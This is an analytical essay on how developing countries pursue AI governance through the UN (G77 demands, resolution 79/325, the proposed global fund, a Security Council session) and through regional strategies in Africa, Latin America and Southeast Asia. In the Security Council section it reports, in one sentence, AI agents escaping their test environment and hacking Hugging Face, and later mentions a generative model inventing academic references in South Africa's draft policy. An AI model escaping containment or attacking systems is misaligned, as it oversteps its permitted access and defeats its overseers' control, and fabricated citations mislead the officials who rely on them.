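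Developing countries failed to get most of the other changes they sought through the UN. Talks on a code of conduct for multinational companies continued until 1992, when the UN abandoned the code and closed its Centre on Transnational Corporations. Negotiations on a code for technology transfer also failed. Expensive oil had hurt the many poor countries that imported it, and the debt crisis that began in 1982 left dozens of governments dependent on IMF loans. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher also preferred to deal with economic questions in institutions where rich countries had more power.

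The G77 is again asking for technology, finance and a larger voice, this time on AI. However, it has no leverage comparable to that of the oil exporters. Congo has tantalum, but China, one of the two leading AI powers, refines most of the strategic minerals.

### The 2024 resolutions and the Compact

In 2024 the United States and China each sought support on AI from the UN General Assembly, which adopted both countries' draft resolutions without a vote. The American draft, adopted on 21 March, dealt with safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. It called on governments not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law and encouraged help for developing countries. The Chinese draft, adopted on 1 July, dealt with capacity-building and had more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. It called for a fair and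 non-discriminatory business environment, wording that suited China's complaints about American export controls on chips.

The G77 did not lead either resolution, but its members' votes help to explain why both powers wrote so much about development. Each power wanted many co-sponsors, and most of the potential ones were in the South. In Cox's terms, these passages were concessions to followers, though inexpensive ones, since neither resolution obliged anyone to pay.

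The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement. Russia threatened the consensus at the last minute by proposing an amendment against interference in countries' internal affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and won by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. African governments had used their numbers to protect a compromise text, which is less familiar than using a majority to outvote the West.

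In the Global Digital Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They also asked the UN Secretary-General to report on voluntary ways to fund AI capacity-building, which kept the UN High-level Advisory Body's proposal for a global fund under consideration.

### How the text of resolution 79/325 changed

Governments took from January to August 2025 to agree on how the two new bodies would work. The co-facilitators, Costa Rica and Spain, produced several drafts that outsiders could compare. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the June draft limited the resolution to non-military AI. That restriction helps explain why delegates in Geneva said little about military AI a year later.

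The June draft also asked the Assembly's president to appoint co-facilitators for consultations on a separate resolution on AI governance. The July draft dropped this request, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The final resolution instead requires the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". This requirement is weaker because governments could meet it with a list of topics, while they would have had to negotiate a separate resolution line by line, even though it would have been only a recommendation.

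The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against an unrelated text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American diplomats were thus willing to be the only ones to oppose a resolution that day, but they allowed the one on AI to pass. Less than six months later, the United States voted against the Scientific Panel's members, which shows that a government can join a consensus to create a body without committing to support it.

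### The Group of 77's statement in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' figures of over 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. By those figures, at least 30 UN members sent no delegation. Other counts of attendance range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. Egriselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, said many member states had been eager "to finally have a say", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

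Speaking for the Group of 77 (G77) and China, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". Accordingly, the G77 proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partnerships. A government that regards AI mainly as a safety problem would instead judge the UN by whether it prevents accidents and misuse.

The group made four requests:

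- Capacity-building should become a permanent part of international cooperation. It should strengthen universities, regulators and public administrations, and not consist only of isolated training courses.
- Governments should put the Secretary-General's options for voluntary financing into practice.
- The Dialogue should connect policy discussions with practical help, by arranging partnerships and technical cooperation.
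- The Scientific Panel, the Dialogue and the rest of the UN system should reinforce one another.

The G77's wording on finance is cautious. The New International Economic Order was about what rich countries owed, whereas the G77 now asks for voluntary funding and names no fund or sum. The South Centre (2026), which can speak more freely than a bloc of governments, asked in Geneva for the proposed Global Fund by name. The G77 was just as cautious about "Data for Development", saying only that it saw merit in exploring the idea further.

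The group did not ask for binding rules or discuss loss of control over frontier models. It also did not mention companies, although they own most of the computing power it wants to share. It accepted the need for safe AI, transparency and human oversight, but said poorer countries would need practical support to apply these principles. This is a reasonable condition for countries whose regulators have no AI specialists.

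Critics rightly object that the statement omits human rights. The G77 did show some concern for them, since it called safeguards against bias and discrimination essential, along with respect for international law, which includes human rights treaties. But it also asked for full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", a government's freedom to choose its own policies. A ministry that wants to use AI to monitor its opponents could welcome all of this. Uruguay, which delivered the statement, referred to human rights law when it spoke for itself, so the omission probably reflects what the whole group could agree on rather than Uruguay's own views. Civil society groups noticed similar gaps in the wider process and asked the co-chairs for a more rights-based approach, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*.

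### Which demands survived

López and her Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET sets out the summary's four areas of emerging agreement, which can be compared with the G77's requests.

| What the G77 asked for | Closest point in the areas of agreement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent capacity-building, with technology transfer | Countries need capacity and not just access, and should have access to relevant technologies | Capacity survived. Technology transfer became access to technology |
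| Voluntary financing put into practice | Sustained investment is essential | The need survived, without a fund, an amount or anyone to pay |
| A Dialogue that arranges practical help | Partnerships and knowledge-sharing are essential | The activities survived, but not the Dialogue's role in arranging them |
| Coherence within the UN system | Existing initiatives should become more coherent | The aim now reaches beyond the UN |

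The G77 had called the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum for cooperation on AI, but the co-chairs called it a "distinctive convening platform", which leaves more room for the OECD and the G7. The co-chairs also made human rights one of the four areas.

Others besides the G77 helped make capacity prominent. Secretary-General António Guterres listed safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities when he opened the Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Governments had also put capacity-building first in their written submissions. Hardly anyone opposes it in principle, but there is disagreement over paying for it.

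The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves and did not negotiate it with governments. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this reduces the summary's political weight. But it also meant that none of the 193 governments could veto a sentence, which may be why human rights appear so clearly in the text.

### The proposed fund

The Secretary-General's report on financing sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop advanced systems. A Global Fund for AI would give every country a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* gives the fund's initial target as $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly from governments and philanthropic foundations. That money could move a group of countries from the lowest tier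 to the next within two to four years, and help some others reach the middle tier.

Guterres adopted the higher figure, $3 billion, at the Delhi summit in February 2026. UN News reported that he called it less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true of the largest companies. Amazon's 2024 sales were about $638 billion, and $3 billion is roughly half of one per cent of that.

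The sum looks smaller when compared with the need. Split equally among the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's survey, it would give each about $25 million. It would pay for about six projects the size of Cassava's African data centres, and Cassava's project would meet only a fraction of regional demand. The fund could train officials, rent computing time and build datasets in neglected languages. It could not provide what the G77 calls the capacity to shape technology, if that means building frontier models.

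No government or company appears to have pledged money to the fund, which Schoemaker still described as proposed in September 2026. Guterres has obtained another kind of contribution, announcing in July that more than 20 countries, including China, would contribute to a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). Countries have nominated training and research centres for the network. These could be useful, but a host country can largely decide what its centre teaches and whose technology it uses to teach it.

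Voluntary funding creates a similar problem for the UN itself. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* reports that the office supporting the Panel and the Dialogue has only a handful of secure posts and relies heavily on donations. The article calls for clear vetting of donors and protection against conflicts of interest. Suppose a cloud company gave the fund free computing time. Researchers in Dakar would benefit at once, but they might build their projects around the company's tools and become its customers when the gift ran out. The fund could reduce this risk by requiring that recipients be able to move their data and models to another provider.

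The Common Fund for Commodities is a discouraging precedent for the AI fund, because governments negotiated it for years and still gave it only an eighth of the proposed amount. Although the AI fund's target is smaller, it has no treaty behind it, and several rich countries are cutting aid. But it also has possible donors with motives that did not exist in the 1970s, including technology companies that would gain customers and Gulf states that want influence in AI.

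### Frontier AI in the Security Council

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can take decisions that bind every UN member. It has 15 members, five of them permanent, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Besides China, seven of its members in 2026 belonged to the G77: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Together, those seven could block any resolution by withholding their votes, but they were too few to pass one.

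France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026, called a ministerial session on AI for 23 September. Britain, the United States and South Korea had called the Council's earlier formal meetings on AI, in 2023, 2024 and 2025 respectively, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the French session as the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Two months before the session, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

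Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the outside speakers wanted. Yoshua Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, and called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what frontier systems can do.

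Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News. She also objected to their being given norms they had too little part in writing. Her objections are closer to Bengio's concern about concentrated power than to either company's proposals. A verification system that Amodei would accept could still leave Congo with no inspectors and no access to the results.

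The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Because the United States has a veto, its opposition makes a binding Security Council decision very unlikely for now. The United States and China, which have the most information to exchange, had meanwhile reached a narrow deal of their own on AI incidents without waiting for the other 191 member states. This may be sensible in an emergency, but it means the other states learn the terms only afterwards.

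A critical scholar could see the meeting as regime shifting by a powerful state, since France moved frontier risk into a body where it has a veto. France had a more ordinary motive too, because a country presides over the Council for only a month at a time and normally uses that month to draw attention to a subject it cares about. Developing countries have also brought AI to the Council when they could. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, then an elected member, organised an informal meeting with Albania on AI and hate speech.

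### When to vote and when to compromise

Nothing in the UN process is binding, and many critics dismiss it for that reason. The Bletchley and Paris declarations from the AI summits are not binding either, and the UN has far more members than the summits. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, has said binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate. The UN's main disadvantage is its distance from the companies, which have made specific promises at summits but none to the General Assembly.

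Voluntary arrangements can still affect what governments do if others publicly examine their records. Schoemaker recommends peer review and cites the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question one another about human rights. In a similar review for AI, governments could ask a rich country how much capacity-building it had paid for and a poorer one how its police used facial recognition, though the G77 would probably be less keen on the question about policing.

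The UN's slow pace is harder to defend. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) expresses doubt that the UN's new bodies could raise the alarm about an AI catastrophe or arrange the cooperation needed to stop it. These bodies were not designed for either task. An annual meeting whose summary appears two months later cannot help during an attack, but governments could use it to agree in advance on whom to call.

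Consensus also weakens wording, as the negotiations over resolution 79/325 showed. The Center on International Cooperation sees this as a trade-off the UN makes for legitimacy. But the Assembly can act without consensus. In February 2026 it appointed the Scientific Panel despite American opposition, and the Panel began work.

Whether developing countries should rely on a majority vote or seek broader support depends on what they need from the minority. A vote is enough to appoint experts, schedule a conference or commission a study of who profits from AI, because the UN can do these things itself. It is much less useful for obtaining money, chips or access to models, since the states and companies that have them can refuse. A weaker text with American, European and Chinese support may then achieve more, as Dupuy's ruling on Libya suggests. The G77 has had little reason so far to test what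 a vote on AI could achieve, because its requests were mild enough for almost everyone to accept.

Other critics dislike the emphasis on governments. Fiona Alexander, in *UN Attempts AI Power Grab. The West Is Unhappy*, objects to moving digital policy from open forums, where companies, engineers and activists take part, to closed rooms in New York. As a former US Commerce Department official, she has reason to prefer forums in which American companies did well, but people whose governments ignore them, such as minorities, could share her concern because a system of one vote per state gives them no say. The Dialogue does admit outsiders, though participants at a Geneva meeting that the Global Network Initiative helped to organise complained that nobody explained how their contributions affected the outcome. The co-chairs could address much of this by publishing a table showing what became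 of each proposal.

### The 2027 Dialogue and the review of the Compact

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must produce the common understandings in time for a high-level review of the Compact that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). According to the summary they start from, governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. Guterres's successor as Secretary-General will take office in January 2027, and the fund may lose momentum if the successor does not take it up.

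Schoemaker thinks the scope of the review will matter more than most governments realise. The Assembly's president will appoint co-facilitators to run it. Governments could check only progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, or they could also examine arrangements that choose their own members, such as the G7's code, the network of testing institutes, the American-led Pax Silica and China's new organisation. Countries outside these groups have no other place to ask how the arrangements affect them. The groups' leaders may resist such questions, and the review could not compel answers, but a refusal would be public.

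A wide review would be a good time for the G77 to propose a date for opening the fund, a minimum share of its money for regulators and independent testing, and a rule that recipients choose their own suppliers. The G77 could also add a sentence on human rights, which would make it harder for rich countries to cite the omission as a reason not to pay.

The move to New York will help some delegations and hinder others. UN members already have ambassadors there, so even a poor government can send somebody to the meetings. AI specialists from its ministries and universities would have to travel and would need American visas, which many Ugandan officials failed to get in September 2026.

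## Regional rules and strategies in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia

In a regional organisation, developing countries can agree on AI rules without American, Chinese or European support. The African Union (AU) has 55 members and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11. No Latin American body plays a comparable leading role on AI, so ministers there meet at summits that UNESCO helps to organise. Critics of AI governance need to know whether these regions make their own rules or pass on rules made elsewhere. If they pass on others' rules, a regional text could make rule-taking look like independence. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion piece from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), states that fewer than one in ten AI governance frameworks originate in the Global South. But origins are hard to trace when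 officials everywhere read the same OECD, UNESCO and EU documents.

Amitav Acharya, an Indian-born IR scholar, offered a better tool in his 2004 article *How Ideas Spread*. He described "norm localisation", in which local leaders take a foreign idea, cut the parts that clash with existing beliefs and practices, and attach the rest to something people already accept. They may also reject the idea or let it replace local practice. In his main case, ASEAN governments in the 1990s took up the European idea that rivals should discuss security together, and fitted it to their habit of informal talks. They rejected a Thai proposal to discuss members' internal affairs more openly because it clashed with their principle of non-interference. Applying Acharya's idea to AI means examining what officials cut and added as well as how much they borrowed.

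### The African Union's strategy

The Executive Council of the African Union (AU), made up mainly of foreign ministers, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra that July. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori call it a guiding light for countries writing national rules. The strategy is not binding and leaves member states to put it into practice. The AU can make binding law, but slowly. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data dates from 2014 and came into force only in 2023, after 15 countries had ratified it.

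The safety section of the AU strategy is a clear example of localisation. It takes its list of threats from a British government paper, cited in a footnote, that accompanied preparations for the Bletchley summit. Like that paper, it sorts the dangers of generative AI into digital, political and physical ones. But it leaves out the British warning that AI could help people assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and gives more space to hate speech, illegal surveillance and the risk that a military AI system might wrongly predict a conflict and so help to start one.

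To address frontier risk, they want the AU Commission to lead Africa's participation in global debates about "future planetary and existential risks", and they propose an annual conference on AI safety and a centre of excellence to study the subject. They also ask for African-led research on AI's risks to the continent, which would reduce the need to borrow a list of risks in future.

The advice on media literacy is much less selective. It follows a UNESCO policy brief, recommends a UNESCO course for officials and suggests that governments observe an annual UNESCO-led week.

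The AU's timetable is slow for such a fast-moving technology. It sets aside 2025 and 2026 for governance frameworks, training and fundraising, and 2027 for a review, with core projects starting in 2028. The AU gives no total cost. It argues that African governments and companies should provide most of the investment so that the continent controls its own AI, but it describes private African finance for AI as insignificant.

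### The Kigali fund

African leaders issued the Africa Declaration in April 2025 at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, that drew 2,000 participants from 97 countries, according to CIPESA's *Why It’s Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* reported that the declaration included a $60 billion fund, which would combine public, private and philanthropic money. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law News Update* (2025) also lists commitments to distributed computing infrastructure, an "Africa-first" market and an Africa AI Council. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* notes that the declaration combines parts of earlier frameworks, including the AU's strategy and the UN's Global Digital Compact.

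The $60 billion target is 20 times what António Guterres wants for a global fund, but it is less than one year of Africa's general infrastructure shortfall, which News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* puts at $68 billion to $100 billion. The article reported in January 2026 that the fund remained "largely on paper". The declaration had no formula for contributions and no timetable, and more than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Some signatories also have more urgent needs. The Central African Republic had an internet penetration of 7.1 per cent when it joined, according to Africa Is Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025).

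New AI institutions in Africa have arrived faster than funding. Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments with business and development partners, set up the Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to partner content in allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The Council first met in person the following March, as Wolfenden (2026) reported in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

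No payment from the Kigali fund appears to have been made public. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched a separate plan, AI 10 Billion, in Nairobi in February 2026. In October, UNDP (2026) described a visit to the bank's headquarters as a move "from launch to delivery". The partners will start in five countries and want to reach 20 by the end of 2027. They speak of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for ten years, which means raising money from others as well as using their own, but they announced no payments.

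In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another fund, of $10 billion, to anchor a wider $50 billion (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). The new fund would have been less necessary if the Kigali fund had been working. The same month, the bank warned that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the worldwide boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

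Private investors have not filled the gap. Launch Base Africa (2026) found in June that European development lenders had sharply reduced their exposure to African AI start-ups and moved towards infrastructure debt and climate finance. Five African fund managers that had backed AI companies in 2025 had disclosed no new AI investment in 2026.

More money would not solve everything. According to SAIIA's article, Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity. Some AI infrastructure exists, such as Cassava's Nvidia-based data centre, but a company built that centre without money from the Kigali fund.

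### South Africa's withdrawn draft

The AU depends on national governments to apply its strategy. South Africa's is one of the best equipped, but in April 2026 its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy that the cabinet had approved weeks earlier. The draft proposed a national AI commission and an insurance fund for harm caused by AI. Malatsi withdrew it because at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist. SAIIA explains that his department had used generative AI to draft the policy and had not checked the results.

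Acharya's theory assumes that local officials knowingly choose what they borrow. Officials who accept a language model's draft without reading it have not made that choice, and they cannot say which country's law or scholar's argument a clause came from. The insurance fund may have been a good idea for South Africa, but readers had no reason to trust the evidence for it.

The episode shows why the AU's plans for training officials matter as much as its principles. It does not show that African governments are unable to write AI policy, since lawyers in rich countries have also submitted invented citations to courts. South Africa also caught the mistake while the policy was still a draft.

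### Latin American declarations and Brazil's bill

In October 2023, ministers and senior officials from about 20 countries met in Chile and signed the Santiago Declaration, a non-binding text on ethical AI. UNESCO organised the meeting with the Chilean government and CAF, a development bank owned mostly by Latin American and Caribbean governments. The signatories took UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as their guide and agreed to work towards a regional council on AI. A year later they met in Uruguay and issued the Montevideo Declaration, which is also non-binding, and a roadmap for cooperation.

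Researchers at a machine-learning meeting in Montevideo wrote an earlier Montevideo Declaration in March 2023. They asked for assessments of AI's risks to take account of Latin American conditions. They had no power to make governments act on it, but they drafted it themselves rather than adapting a text someone had given them.

Latin American governments joined in adopting UNESCO's recommendation, though they had no vote on the EU's AI Act, so the ministers' declarations were not simply imported. Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance* points to Spain as another channel of influence because its thinking on AI has much in common with that of Latin American governments, although this similarity does not show who learned from whom.

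Brazil's AI bill goes further than any regional declaration. A commission of jurists drafted it in 2022, and the Senate passed a revised version in December 2024. Like the European law, it bans some uses of AI, sets strict duties for high-risk ones and adds duties for general-purpose systems that pose a systemic risk. Companies could face fines of up to 50 million reais or 2 per cent of revenue for a breach. People affected by high-risk systems could ask for an explanation and a human review.

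The senators also changed the European model. After a campaign by Brazilian artists, they required developers to pay for copyrighted works used in training, whereas EU law mainly lets copyright holders opt out. But they removed social networks' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list, which suited the platforms. Adapting a borrowed rule can therefore weaken or strengthen it, depending on who has influence at home.

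The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where it was still in a special committee at the start of 2026. If the deputies amend it, the Senate has to vote again.

Smaller countries may find the European model harder to apply. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, Sequera Buzarquis, writing for the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, argues that such laws assume mature institutions and stable administration, which Paraguay and many other countries lack. The piece is equally critical of a lighter option, the regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out a product under supervision and relaxed rules. Paraguay's technology ministry recommended testing sandboxes before the country passes an AI law. TEDIC objects that the experiments would use real people's data without clear protection if something went wrong.

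### Latam-GPT

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) released Latam-GPT, a regional language model, in February 2026. Universities, libraries and public bodies in several countries supplied text about Latin American history, law and culture, much of which is scarce in the data that American companies use. The developers reported spending about $550,000, mostly from CAF and CENIA itself, which is less than one hundred-thousandth of the Kigali fund's target.

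The budget was so small partly because the developers continued training Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on Amazon's cloud instead of starting from scratch. Acharya's idea fits this rather well, because they kept the foreign model and added local knowledge. But they had no say in how Meta trained the original model, and nobody can fully remove what it learned. Southeast Asian developers have made a similar choice with different suppliers. According to SAIIA's article, Malaysia built its national AI programme on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Llama. The article names InkubaLM, a small model for isiZulu, isiXhosa and other African languages, as a rare example of a model that African teams both built and own.

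Latam-GPT cannot match the leading commercial models in general ability, so a school or court that needs the best reasoning may still buy a commercial model. Latam-GPT is more useful as a public resource that others can inspect and adapt. It serves some Latin Americans better than others, since its first version works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese. TEDIC counts more than 400 Indigenous languages in the region that language models hardly cover. The group wants speakers of these languages to help design such systems, and to give free, prior and informed consent before developers train on their languages.

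### Why Southeast Asian governments chose guidance

ASEAN's digital ministers published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The voluntary guide has seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centricity, and practical advice for companies that design or use AI. Much of its structure, including the advice to decide how closely humans should supervise each decision, comes from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework.

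A supplement on generative AI followed in January 2025. It covers problems such as deepfakes, false answers, copyright and leaks of private data, and recommends testing, incident reporting and ways to show where content came from. Its nine headings also follow a Singaporean framework, published in 2024. A small company in Laos that uses the regional guide may therefore be following a largely Singaporean approach.

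There were several reasons to avoid a common law:

- ASEAN decides by consensus and its members avoid interfering in each other's affairs. It has no parliament that can legislate for them and no regulator to enforce a common AI law.
- Its members include Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, and Myanmar, which is in a civil war. Few rules would suit both.
- Governments wanted AI investment and feared that strict rules would send it elsewhere. Reuters reported in October 2023 that officials had sent a draft of the guide to companies including Google, IBM and Meta for comment, while European officials were trying to persuade Asian governments to adopt rules like their own.
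- Members want to work with rival powers. Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) describes how ASEAN acknowledged China's governance initiative and also promised to develop compatible approaches with the United States. A binding text close to either country's model would have made this harder.

ASEAN members have signed binding trade agreements with one another, so institutional weakness does not fully explain why they chose a guide for AI. They accept common obligations when they expect to gain from them. They were less certain of the gain on AI, and they could revise a guide within a year. The guide did not prevent a stricter national approach in Vietnam, where the National Assembly passed an AI act in December 2025.

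ASEAN leaders agreed in October 2025, under Malaysia's chairmanship, to establish an AI safety network. The network is meant for shared research, training and exchanging good practice, and has no authority to stop a model's release. But it could give smaller members access to results from testing models in their own languages, which none of them could afford to produce alone.

### The three regions compared

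| | Africa | Latin America | Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The AU strategy and Kigali declaration are not binding | The declarations are not binding. Brazil's bill would be, within Brazil | The guide and supplement are voluntary |
| Money | $60 billion target for the Kigali fund, with no known payments. A separate plan aims for $1 billion a year | No regional AI fund of similar size. Latam-GPT cost about $550,000 | No fund attached to the guide |
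| Frontier risk | A subject for global debates, with plans for a conference and a centre of excellence | The declarations concentrate on ethics. Brazil's bill has duties for systemic risk | Advice on testing and incidents, and a safety network |
| Borrowed text | A British list of threats and UNESCO's advice on media literacy | UNESCO's ethics recommendation. Brazil's bill resembles the EU's AI Act | Two Singaporean frameworks |
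| Outside funders | UNESCO, the Gates Foundation and UNDP, among others | UNESCO. CAF is mostly regional but has Spain and Portugal as shareholders | Google's charitable arm gave $5 million for AI training through the ASEAN Foundation |

All the regions drew on existing texts, but none copied a foreign one whole. The most binding proposals are national rather than regional. Acharya's work would lead one to expect this in ASEAN, but it is more surprising in Latin America, where governments have long accepted the rulings of a regional human rights court.

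### The Cambridge study

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) gives the most optimistic account of regional AI governance. It draws on 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the AU, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and 71 from the G20. A language model did the first round of coding. The researchers then checked the quotations by hand, developed themes and mapped the connections between them.

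APEC, the G20, the AU and ASEAN all gave priority to the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy, but they differed over method. On data, for example, APEC and the G20 favoured free movement across borders, while the AU and ASEAN put more weight on sovereignty. Turobov and colleagues call this pattern "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can achieve the same outcome. To reduce bias, APEC uses regulatory sandboxes, ASEAN asks for safeguards when companies deploy a system, and the AU commits itself to data that represent Africans. If all these approaches work, governments can cooperate without adopting one another's laws.

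They also conclude that a region can gain influence by hosting discussions between rivals, even if it does not lead in the technology. They add that governments cooperate more easily on a shared problem, such as drought or a pandemic, than on abstract principles. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) warns that Western governments may be marginalised if they insist on exporting their own rules.

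The study is good evidence of what officials put on their agendas but much weaker evidence of outcomes, because the researchers analysed texts and did not measure whether anyone's treatment improved. Under their method, the $60 billion promise in Kigali would count as a commitment to investment whether or not anybody paid. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), a follow-up essay that draws on 1,041 documents, makes the stronger claim that four different approaches to transparency all lead to AI decisions that people can examine, contest and correct. But an Indonesian refused a loan by a bank's algorithm cannot enforce ASEAN's guide against the bank, and would have to rely on national law to examine, contest and correct the decision.

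The example of bias has a similar problem. Turobov and colleagues write in one place that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards and in another that it relies on voluntary standards. Only the second description fits the guide. A sandbox also doesn't protect against bias merely by existing. Sequera Buzarquis cites research by Lucía Camacho that found only generic references to fundamental rights in Latin American and European sandboxes.

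Turobov also believes that the regions reached similar priorities independently, which would make their agreement durable, but the footnotes suggest otherwise. The AU borrowed from Britain and UNESCO, Latin American ministers used UNESCO's text, and the G20 took its AI principles from the OECD. Arab News adds that the World Bank appears at the centre of several groups of developing countries with similar AI policies. The convergence must be partly due to common advisers, though common problems probably contributed too.

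The study is also unclear about who belongs to the "global majority". In the study's summary, this group accounts for 62 per cent of the world's GDP and rejects a choice between Washington and Beijing. But 62 per cent is the share of APEC, whose members include both the United States and China, as well as Australia, Canada and Japan.

The claim that hosting brings influence is plausible for ASEAN, which does bring rivals together, but it would be more convincing if the rivals had made concessions as a result. The United States obtained the clauses it wanted on source code from Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia separately.

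Functional equivalence is still a useful idea because it can be tested. Researchers could send matched loan applications to lenders in Jakarta, Lagos and São Paulo, then record how often each lender explained a refusal and corrected a mistake. Similar results under the three sets of rules would give governments good reason to recognise each other's approaches, and if the results differed, researchers would know which approach to improve.

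### Governments, donors and citizens

Some critics doubt that regional bodies represent their regions. Governments run these bodies and foreign donors pay for part of their work, so ordinary people in Africa or Southeast Asia may have little more influence over the African Union or ASEAN than over the European Union.

Donors are involved in African AI initiatives. The African Union credited UNESCO with "Technical and Financial support" in its *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), but only with technical support in the final version. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) reports that the Gates Foundation supported the launch of the Kigali declaration, which the Kenyan start-up Qhala unveiled. UNDP contributes expertise to AI 10 Billion through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which the G7 endorsed. In June 2026,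 African innovators signed seven partnerships with Italian and other European companies under that hub (Whitehead, *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna*, 2026).

A donor can support a strategy without choosing its content. UNESCO may have paid for meetings at which African officials wrote what they wanted. The AU's drafters included a warning about illegal surveillance, which few governments would volunteer, and preferred African to foreign investment. Donors probably have more influence over which parts of a strategy happen first. A foundation that cares about health can fund clinical AI next year, while training for data protection inspectors is delayed until indebted governments can pay for it.

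Sequera Buzarquis reports that civil society groups were shut out of the negotiations at the Paris and Delhi summits and describes their role in AI governance as largely symbolic. TEDIC wants testimony in local languages and regional meetings before each global one that have real power over the agenda. It also asks for protection against reprisals, because people who document harm from AI have faced lawsuits and smear campaigns.

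Civil society groups face the same question about representation. Few have members who elect their leaders, and many rely on foreign money too. TEDIC belongs to the Global Network Initiative, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Cambridge researchers, who defend the regional bodies, had a grant from the American MacArthur Foundation. Funding is a reason to check the arguments in this debate, but it is probably not enough to reject any of them.

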